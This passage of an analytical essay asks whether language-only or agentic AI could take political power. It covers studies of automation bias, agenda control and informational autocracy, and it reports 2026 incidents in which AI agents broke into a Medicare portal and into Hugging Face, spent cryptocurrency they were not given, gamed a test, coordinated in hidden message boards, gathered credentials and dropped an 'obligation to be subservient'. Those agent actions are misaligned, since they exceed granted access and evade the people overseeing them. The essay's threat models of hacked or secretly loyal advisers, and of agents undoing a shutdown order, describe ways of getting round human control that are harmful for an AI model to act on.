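A human holds the authority in every row, and in most rows a human can also switch the AI off. The AI's supplier has power too. During Miller's campaign, OpenAI took action against VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If Miller had already been mayor and had kept his promise to let VIC make the decisions, OpenAI, a company in California, could have removed the city's decision-maker.

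### Do professionals notice when the advice is wrong?

Keeping a person in charge is a protection only if that person can recognise bad advice. Experiments suggest that even well-trained people often can't.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those who used it.

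*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after being shown a category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggested category was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

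Training doesn't seem to stop people from following bad advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those given sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%.

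Civil servants might be more sceptical. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. Even if people defer equally to experts and machines, a bad AI adviser could do more harm than a bad human adviser in one office, because a single AI could give the same advice to every office in the country.

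All of these participants also saw far more errors than a good system would make. An official whose system makes one mistake in 500 files has less reason to keep checking for mistakes.

### Ruling by choosing the options

An adviser can have power over a decision even if the official examines every option carefully. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl's approach, which looked at who prevails in open disputes, missed a second kind of power, the ability to keep an issue from coming up. A mayor who keeps the council from discussing a factory's smoke doesn't need to win a vote on it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third kind, shaping what people want, so that the residents don't think to complain about the smoke.

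The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out in 1978 how much someone can gain by controlling the agenda. Suppose a minister thinks a flood barrier should cost $100 million, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the minister approves nothing, the budget stays at $40 million. An adviser who wants a huge barrier presents a single plan, for $155 million. The plan is $55 million more than the minister wants, but rejecting it would leave the budget $60 million short, so the minister approves it. The minister has full legal authority and has made no mistake, yet the result is much closer to what the adviser wanted.

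Now suppose the minister's staff can draw up their own plan for $90 million. The adviser can no longer get anything above $110 million accepted. The quality of the best alternative that someone else can produce limits what the adviser can get accepted.

Procurement gives an AI many chances to steer officials' decisions. A specification that requires asphalt from within 30 kilometres can leave only one eligible bidder, and a low price ceiling can drive away all but the most desperate companies. If a biased AI set both, an honest official could follow every rule and still choose the company the AI favoured.

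A chatbot might also leave out an option only because few people have written about it. The danger is greater if the omissions consistently benefit someone. Forethought warns that an AI with a secret loyalty could give misleading technical and strategic advice to the opponents of whoever it serves. Such an AI could also use agenda control, choosing which options to mention, without making a false statement that someone could catch.

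### One adviser for a whole army

Forethought's coup report also raises the possibility that plotters could hack an AI adviser that other officers rely on. If every officer in an army used the same adviser, the plotters could use it to tell them all that a coup had already succeeded.

Officers in a coup try to back the side they expect others to back, and the AI adviser could shape those expectations better than a radio station. Every officer knows that the others use it, so even one who doubts its report will expect colleagues to believe it. Unlike a radio announcer, the adviser can also answer questions. It could tell a suspicious colonel which neighbouring regiments have joined, and tell those regiments that his has joined.

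The plan needs a single supplier, or at least a single system that the plotters have broken into. Officers must also trust the adviser on this subject, and they might not, even if it plans their fuel deliveries well. In a stable democracy, they would probably assume that such a message came from a fault or an enemy attack. Finally, officers must have no independent way to check the report and warn one another.

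That last condition is hard to meet. If 200 commanders receive the message and each has a 5% chance of checking it some other way, about ten will check on average, and the chance that nobody checks is less than 1 in 20,000. But those ten can stop the coup only if they reach the others in time. An AI that only produces language couldn't block their calls, so the plotters would have to cut the lines themselves or use an AI with tools.

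A second supplier of advisers might not help much without those calls. In the example of an army with ten units, the adviser would only have to deceive one unit into joining the plotters' unit, and the other eight would follow one after another. Officers with a different adviser would have to warn the deceived unit before it moved.

Even if the plan worked, it wouldn't give the adviser political control. If plotters had hacked the adviser, they would be using it as earlier plotters used captured radio stations. If the adviser had lied for its own reasons, it would have chosen the country's ruler that night, but the officers would be obeying the general they thought had won. They would stop trusting the adviser once they discovered the lie, though perhaps too late to restore the old government.

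### Better government or an artificial state?

An AI that people openly trust keeps its influence longer than one that depends on a lie, and there are good reasons to trust some AIs. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of who would fail to appear in court. It estimated that following the algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 42% without any increase in crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Officials who approve an algorithm's recommendations without checking them may therefore sometimes get better results than officials who overrule it.

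Rama makes a similar case for Diella. According to the Media and Information Agency, he expects businesses to save time and money because the system will collect their documents from more than 40 public registers, and he promises complete transparency. He also boasts that contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If those figures are right, Albania made most of the possible improvement on that measure before Diella had any part in awarding tenders.

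AI could also strengthen the people who watch officials. Page describes software called Rosie, which activists in Brazil launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie publishes the claims it flags so that anyone can examine them, and it has no power over the politicians.

The historian Jill Lepore thinks the general direction is much worse. She warns of an *artificial state*, in which government operates "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions", and corporations ultimately control the machines. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), she thinks the artificial state is incomplete but being built quickly. She rejects the idea that it is inevitable and asks who decided that people should live this way.

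Lepore's argument combines two complaints that don't always apply together. Diella's supporters in parliament won an election, so voters consented at least indirectly, and the prime minister controls the system more than any company does. Automated phone booking, another of her examples, may be maddening, but it doesn't make binding decisions for a state. Her question about who decided is harder to dismiss. When officials gradually go from consulting an AI to signing whatever it produces, there may be no moment when anyone could have voted against the change.

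The evidence for delegation also comes from narrow tasks. A court can count how many defendants fail to appear, but nobody can tell from records whether a country should have built a flood barrier or a hospital. Even on a narrow task, an AI with a good average can be abused. If it is right about 95% of tenders and officials catch half of its errors, only one award in 40 will be wrong. That might be an excellent result for the public, but the system's owner could still use those few awards to make a friend very rich.

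### Taking the power back

Albania's government could drop Diella now and hardly anyone's work would change. Ten years after the new procurement system opened, the government would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so could be harder because the officials who knew how to write a specification might have retired.

Skills can fade much faster than that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started to use AI in some colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The drop appeared within months, though something else may have caused it, since the researchers didn't assign doctors at random.

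Agenda control would also grow stronger if officials lost their skills, even if the law stayed the same. The minister with a capable staff could reject any flood barrier costing more than $110 million. Without that staff, the minister would accept almost any barrier costing up to $160 million, or up to $200 million if rejecting the AI's plan meant having no barrier at all.

A state can depend on an AI without being ruled by it. Every modern state depends on its electricity grid, which has no aims. A state that can't manage without its AI loses political control only if the AI, or whoever runs it, uses that dependence to get decisions the government would otherwise refuse. A supplier could do this openly by threatening to withdraw the service during a budget dispute. An AI that only produced language could threaten to give bad advice or none, but the threat would be serious only if nobody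 else could do the work.

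## What changes when an AI's text can run code, spend money and hire people?

An AI adviser that recommends paying an invoice needs an official to pay it, unless its text goes directly to the bank's software, which then moves the money.

An AI *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out what it writes. If someone asks an agent to book a hall for 200 people, the model writes a command to search for halls, and a program runs the search and returns the results as text. The model then writes an email to one of the halls, the program sends it, and the reply also comes back as text. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. The model only produces text, and its owner doesn't have to read any of it. In four security tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without any messages from a human.

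Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, count a system as an agent only if it can choose its own tools and change things on a computer. They point out that a chatbot often does harm when a user acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. This brings agents closer to physical control than systems that only produce text.

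### Money

An AI limited to language has trouble building a coalition because it can offer only promises. With a bank account, it could pay people to join even if they don't care about its arguments.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired staff, but it also muddled their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. An earlier AI-run vending machine, which Andon Labs had helped set up, went bankrupt after newspaper reporters persuaded it to give away its stock. An AI would have to manage money better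 than these systems did to gain political power by spending it.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's staff work for Andon Labs, not for Luna. After one of them had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna influenced the dismissal, but only its owners had the authority to dismiss the worker.

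$100,000 also buys little political support. Split into bribes for a hundred officers, it comes to $1,000 each, which is little reason to risk execution. A much richer AI could offer more, but a bank account is normally in the name of a person or company, and a court can freeze it.

Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, and at least one agent has spent some without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which an OpenAI model found a wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used it to pay for something its task required. The model's written reasoning expressed doubt that it had permission, but concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number but found none. Both models sought money for a single purchase, but buying loyalty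 takes a steady income, because supporters who expect the payments to stop have little reason to stay.

### Hired people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent able to hire people gains the physical abilities of a person. It can have someone drive a car, move an object or attend a meeting. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was built for agents to hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count.

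There was much less work than these numbers suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly listed on the site one day in February. The jobs had attracted about 51,000 applications. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of anyone filling them. A reporter for Ars Technica worked on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

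About a third of the jobs came through channels meant for software, though a person can use those too. Median pay was $25 per worker, so Luna's $100,000 would have paid 4,000 workers at that rate. Jobs that manipulated social media typically paid only about $1 per person, and one had 500 places, so an operator could hire real people to pose as a crowd of supporters.

Workers on the site couldn't tell who was employing them. The platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster that had used a software channel. Each worker also sees only one task. One person could photograph a square, another collect a box of flags and a third hire a stage without knowing they were all preparing the same rally. This makes a plan easier to hide than if everyone involved had to believe in it. But a coup needs people who will stay when the police arrive, and people who take a $25 errand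 from a stranger have no reason to do that.

Agents can also gather people without paying them. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes four agents that set out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. After weeks of emailing venues, they brought 23 people together in San Francisco. Today's agents are far more capable and would probably organise such an event better, but the guests would still be free to leave. When an agent hires people, JURIST notes, there is usually a company or developer behind it. Any power gained from the workers' labour would most likely go to that company or developer.

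### Access to computers

A plotter could use computer access to gather information and cause disruption. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also read parts of the server's program files and left a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept lasting access.

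OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

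The Medicare case is one of several in which companies discovered late what their agents had done.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Their assigned task | When the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | A security exercise | August |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | By 12 August |
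| 26 June | An OpenAI agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency | A test that required a payment | September |
| July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Security tests | 19 to 20 July |

The July incident was the most serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to work separately but left messages for one another and began dividing the work. Their activity had already knocked out one of the company's internal services. OpenAI unknowingly wiped the messages when it rebuilt that service, and the agents started a new message board almost at once. The agents later gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

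A hacker with that much access to a government could do a lot of damage. Modern states act on what their databases contain, so the hacker could stop a person's pension by altering the right entry, without giving anybody an order. The hacker could also use stolen files to blackmail a minister. But officials who discovered the change would restore the pension, and they wouldn't start taking instructions from whoever had stopped it.

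The long delays happened more because the agents were unwatched than because they hid well. Even so, three months is much longer than a coup usually needs. Outside researchers also found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an almost abandoned German wiki, in an episode that OpenAI hadn't made public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But companies usually keep a written record of what their agents do, which human conspirators rarely leave for their opponents. Anthropic searched about 481 million such records after its first incidents came to light.

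### Were the agents seeking power?

AI agents that can access a government's computers are dangerous whatever their aims. But to take over a state, they would have to pursue control for much longer than a single job takes, and there is little sign so far that they do.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Its evidence predates the July incident, but OpenAI similarly explained that the agents in that incident were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Many of the agents had found the right answers days earlier and kept going because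 they wrongly believed that the grading software required more.

Anthropic likewise found no model in its four incidents that pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done. It had reported in July that none of the models then known to be involved had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape.

The models' motives are hard to establish. Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real companies because they thought they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, it usually continued the attack.

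Some of the July agents also stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. The collecting of passwords and access is the strongest evidence in these incidents of something like power-seeking, because the agents were gathering the means to act before they had a particular use for them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports another suggestive case, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". An agent that meant to gain power would probably have to escape such an obligation, though escaping it wouldn't in itself give the agent power over anyone.

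An AI agent can gain some power even if power isn't its goal. If persistent agents keep acquiring money and access while completing their tasks, someone with political aims could later use both.

### Can an AI do whatever a remote worker can?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. Its companion website argues that an AI with direct access to the internet can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. The AI could get physical help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking them.

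Events in 2026 support much of this. Agents have hired staff, paid for services and broken into a government portal, all of which people also do from home. But "anything" overstates what current systems can do, since a competent remote manager would probably have ordered less stock than Luna did. Agents are improving quickly, so this objection may not hold for long.

A better reply is that millions of people work remotely without taking over states, but that is partly because one person can only do so much. Ten thousand copies of an agent running day and night would work as many hours as 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks. The copies could also share what they learned far faster than people can, and they might all pursue the same aim, unlike a human workforce of that size.

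Even so, 42,000 remote workers who agreed about everything couldn't dismiss a judge, though they could flood the court with complaints, read the judge's email and pay a crowd to stand outside. More labour makes an AI better at what remote workers do, but it doesn't give the AI command of an army.

In late 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini led a revolution in Iran from a village outside Paris, sending messages by telephone and cassette tape. Supporters copied the tapes and played them in mosques, and millions of people marched against the Shah. Khomeini flew home on 1 February 1979, and ten days later the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. He had worked almost entirely through language, but he was already a senior cleric with a large following and a network of people who considered it a duty to obey him. An AI agent could copy the recordings more cheaply, but it would be much harder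 for it to gain that kind of religious authority.

Khomeini was also hard to cut off. Iraq, where he had spent most of his exile, forced him out in October 1978, and he carried on from France. Most AI agents couldn't move so easily. Nearly all of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies could stop most of them. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. Locking away a model wouldn't work if its weights were already public, and OpenAI expects open-weight models to match its July agents soon. Those models would still need electricity, hardware and someone willing to host them.

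The reply about remote workers is much weaker against the book's main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, because killing people, unlike governing them, doesn't require their obedience.

### How many systems are still language-only?

Very few of the leading AI products are strictly language-only. Staufer and colleagues' index contains 12 chat applications with tools, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, five agents that operate browsers or whole computers, and 13 that automate office work. The index includes only agents, so it can't show what share of all AI systems are agents. But companies were adopting agents quickly even before the latest models. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them.

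A chatbot whose only tool is web search also fails the strict test, because its queries run on other people's computers, even though they change almost nothing there. Nobody has counted the systems that pass, but they are mostly simple ones, such as a model on a laptop with no tools or the chatbots in persuasion experiments.

"Language-only" now describes particular uses of AI better than it describes most AI products. In many everyday conversations, a person still reads the answer and decides what to do. If a president asks whether to dismiss a general, an assistant that only produces text can only give advice, but one that can use the president's email could send the dismissal itself. The general might not realise that an AI had written it, since most of the agents in the index don't identify themselves as AI by default.

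## Can political control be held without command of physical force?

An AI that used a president's email to dismiss a general might succeed for a few hours, but the general would probably telephone the president, who could cancel the dismissal. Plotters can seize a state in a day, before most people know what is happening, but to hold it they have to deal with people who have had time to talk to each other and refuse to obey.

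Hobbes and Weber thought a state needs force, though a government can go a long time without using much of it. Whether words could replace force depends on what a ruler has to keep doing to stay in power.

| What holding power requires | What words can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting opposition | Question informers, interpret messages | Access to the messages, people willing to talk |
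| Punishing it | Threaten and shame people | Someone to make arrests and guard prisons |
| Paying supporters | Promise money and order payments | Tax collectors and a treasury |
| Keeping power and food flowing | Plan and give instructions | Engineers, drivers and farmers who keep working |
| Surviving exposure | Deny, distract and blame others | Supporters who stay when nobody believes the denials |

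An AI could supply most of the middle column very cheaply. The last column is mainly people, and a ruler with standing can get them to work by giving orders. The ruler has a problem when some of them stop obeying. If one town refuses to pay its taxes and nobody comes to collect them, the next town has less reason to pay.

### Informational autocrats

Some modern dictators have held power with surprisingly little violence. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers who survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent. Informational autocrats such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore held elections, talked about the economy and hid much of the repression they used, whereas Stalin terrorised people and demanded devotion to an ideology.

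In their theory, most citizens can't directly see whether the ruler is competent. They judge by their living standards, propaganda and what a better-informed elite says in independent media. If they decide the ruler is incompetent, they revolt. The ruler can censor the media or buy the elite's silence, but that leaves less money for raising living standards. Ruling this way works best in moderately developed countries. Rich countries have too many educated people to silence, and in poor countries repression is often cheaper.

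Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners at their peak fell from 59% of those who started in the 1970s to 16% of those who started in the 2000s.

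Concealment also seems to work on much of the public. In countries with heavy censorship, people with degrees were up to about eight percentage points less likely than others to say the media were free, but there was no such gap in countries with a free press.

However, a low number of killings doesn't prove that fear is unimportant. A ruler who jails a thousand people in the first year may need to jail few in the tenth, because people remember the earlier arrests. Guriev and Treisman allow for this by averaging killings over each ruler's whole time in office, but this doesn't account for fear left over from a previous ruler.

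### What silence cost in Peru

Records from Peru in the 1990s show what one such government paid to control information. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and television owners. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the meetings, partly so he could threaten anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare his payments from 1998 to 2000.

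| Whom he bribed | Total per month |
|---|---|
| Television channels | More than $3 million |
| Politicians, to get a majority in Congress | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | About $250,000, partly a guess |

A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much in bribes from Montesinos as a judge or politician did, partly because the owners had more bargaining power. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members and could choose the cheapest. To decide a Supreme Court case, he needed only three of the five judges on a panel. But he had to silence every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him.

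McMillan and Zoido also argue that television was the most dangerous check on the government because it gives citizens the common knowledge they need to protest together.

Judges' smaller bribes don't mean that judges were unimportant, since a friendly judge could help silence a channel. Television owners were also richer, so small bribes might not have tempted them, though many of their companies were deep in debt.

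Montesinos didn't bribe Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition congressman released a video of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and then the bigger channels broadcast it. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

### The police behind the propaganda

Besides paying bribes, Montesinos tapped the telephones of enemies and allies and ran death squads. In 1992 Fujimori had closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. When the television owner Baruch Ivcher broadcast reports about torture by the intelligence service, the government took away his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of his channel to other shareholders. This required no violence against Ivcher, but the judge's ruling mattered because police would enforce it. The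 owners who took bribes could see what had happened to Ivcher when he stopped cooperating.

Guriev and Treisman's other cases also had force in reserve. Lee boasted that he had once ended a student occupation without violence by cutting off the water and electricity and waiting, but he also cordoned off the area around the schools, which takes police. Of the rulers who took office in the 2000s, 44% held more than 100 political prisoners at their peak, and 74% faced allegations of torturing dissidents. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) sets out a formal version of the theory, in which a dictator can spend money on equipping the police to put down uprisings, among other things.

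Exposure is most dangerous to rulers who rely most on words. Muammar Gaddafi boasted of executing opponents on television, so a leaked video of an execution would hardly have hurt him. Fujimori's government, by contrast, fell after a video of a bribe became public. A ruler whose reputation collapses can still turn to open repression, as Turkey's government may have done after the 2016 coup attempt, when it detained tens of thousands of people. An AI could not do this if nobody with a gun obeyed it.

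### Reading everyone's messages

Language models could greatly reduce the human work needed to detect opposition. A computer could already search messages for the word "strike", but somebody had to read the results to find the ones about refusing to work. A language model can sort messages by meaning, summarise a person's complaints and rank people by how likely they seem to organise others.

Suppose 50 million adults each send forty 15-word messages a day, or 30 billion words in total. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so a state would need 250,000 people to read everything. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. If a small language model cost ten cents per million words, it could process all the messages for $3,000 a day.

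Governments and their suppliers have started to build such tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's developers claimed that it sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in the West, but OpenAI couldn't verify this claim. The next month, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was training a language model on Palestinians' intercepted phone calls and text messages. Neither report shows how well the tools work.

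Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six older kinds of AI system for surveillance and policing, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China. They found features that help repression in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features themselves to differ. In some systems, for instance, police could use other agencies' data, or staff often didn't check the machine's output as they were supposed to. An elected leader who wanted to target opponents might therefore find much of the equipment already in place.

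But a ruler with a list of suspects still needs a way to arrest them. Suppose 5,000 of the 50 million adults are organising opposition, and a system finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It produces a list of about 504,000 people, fewer than 1% of whom are organisers. The ruler could have the AI examine the list more closely, or send everyone on it a threatening message. Many would probably keep quiet at first. Others would ignore the warning, and if no one arrested them, the next warning would frighten fewer people.

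The Stasi had informers throughout the East German opposition. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, while armed police and soldiers waited nearby. The authorities held these forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better information about the marchers wouldn't have helped a government that was unwilling to shoot them.

### What subjects dare to say

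Frightened people also make poor informants. Romania's secret police was among the most feared in Europe, and out of fear people had learned to applaud the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu regardless of what they thought. In December 1989 he addressed a large crowd that his party had assembled to cheer him, and he looked bewildered when people began to jeer. Soldiers executed him four days later.

A language model that reads citizens' messages will struggle to identify a ruler's opponents if they hide their views. Suppose half the population supports the ruler, and 95% of supporters and 90% of opponents praise the ruler in writing. Someone who writes praise then has about a 51% chance of being a supporter, barely more than the 50% for the whole population. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have warned that censorship and self-censorship distort the data from which an autocracy's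 AI learns. Guriev and Treisman cite research suggesting that partly competitive elections can help a dictator by showing where support is weak.

People might be more honest with chatbots, since many already tell them things they wouldn't tell a colleague. But people would become more careful once they heard that a neighbour's confession had reached the police.

An AI ruler that only used language would also depend on officials to tell it whether they had carried out its orders. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports while tens of millions of people starved. An AI relying on similar reports could make the same mistake, however well it reasoned. Cameras and sensors would help, but people would have to install them and could tamper with them.

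### Soldiers that can't refuse

Violence is risky for a ruler partly because soldiers may change sides. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns between 1989 and 2011 in which governments killed more than 25 people while suppressing unarmed protests. Members of the security forces defected in 17% of these cases, and the killings brought more people into the opposition in 30%.

Machines that obey only one person, which several of the military routes in the coup report rely on, would remove the first danger but not the second. Their owner wouldn't have to pay them or convince them that the protesters were traitors. People would still have to charge, arm and repair them, though a mechanic in a depot may find it easier to go along with a massacre than a soldier facing the crowd would.

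Armies already have large numbers of drones and ground robots. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before, and to supply its forces with 15,000 ground robots. That July, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. But people steered most of these machines, and human operators can refuse orders, just as other soldiers can.

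Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). Other counts differ widely. One is 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), while the head of an industry body puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

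Most of these robots don't do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint, another research firm, estimates that over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics (reported in 杨, 2026, *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*).

A country of 50 million people with three police officers per thousand has 150,000 officers. At IDC's rate for early 2026, manufacturers worldwide would take three years to ship that many humanoid robots, and today's models couldn't do police work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, points out that dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. Handcuffing someone who is struggling would be harder still. Drones could more easily threaten a crowd or kill people in it, which may be enough for a ruthless ruler to hold control for a while.

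### Does control of the computers bring control of the state?

If machines did a state's policing, its rulers would need to control the computers that ran them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines how a government could lose that control even if every AI agent followed its own rules. The title means that a government has lost an essential power over important computing, such as the power to stop a program, and has no independent way to get it back.

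In Sahoo and Shenk's example, civilian leaders order a dangerous military program to stop. Five AI agents manage the computers. The scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The order doesn't cover this copy because it didn't exist when the leaders gave the order. Another agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, then starts the copy. No single agent could have undone the order from that starting point, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand and ran no experiment, so the example shows what such permissions would allow but doesn't measure how often real agents would do it.

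They don't claim that the agents would then govern. "Political power is not stored in a data centre," they write. Officials and commanders would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to win over the armed forces, before control of computing became control of a state. The civilian leaders in the example could still send engineers with a police escort to cut off the electricity, unless the police took the other side.

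A less visible danger is that officials would stop giving orders they expected the AI system to reject. Ministers would keep their titles while the system limited what they could decide. Sahoo and Shenk call this institutional capture. It requires AI with tools, because an AI that only advised ministers couldn't block their orders.

### How long would an AI ruler need people?

An AI also depends on the people who make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its machines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI *self-sufficient* if it could survive and keep growing its population after every human had died. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, she says AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years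 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, and software is improving fast. Lee replies that robots also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. Six years ago he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He also doubts that AI could easily learn to run a chip factory, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that work because automating it would be profitable.

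By one guess, tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 462* that AI's progress towards self-sufficiency measures how much bargaining power humans are losing.

An AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to rule, since no human ruler has been; Stalin, for example, couldn't have run a power station. A ruler's hold on power depends on whether the people the ruler relies on can stop work together, and how soon that would hurt. Staff at a power station could shut down a data centre almost at once if it had no other supply, but a strike at a chip factory might take years to weaken an AI that already had plenty of chips.

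The number of people also matters because a small group is easier to bribe or threaten. Cotra worries most about the stage when thousands or hundreds of people would be enough.

Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, if tens of millions of people wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. This would be close to rule by language alone. He hopes nobody would put up with it, and anyone could take out their earpiece. But if people nearby would then be told to seize that person, and everyone expected them to obey, the AI would command physical force without robots, much as a general does. Its control would last only as long as people expected each other to obey, and a crowd that removed its earpieces in public could end that expectation within an hour.

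### Using words to get robots

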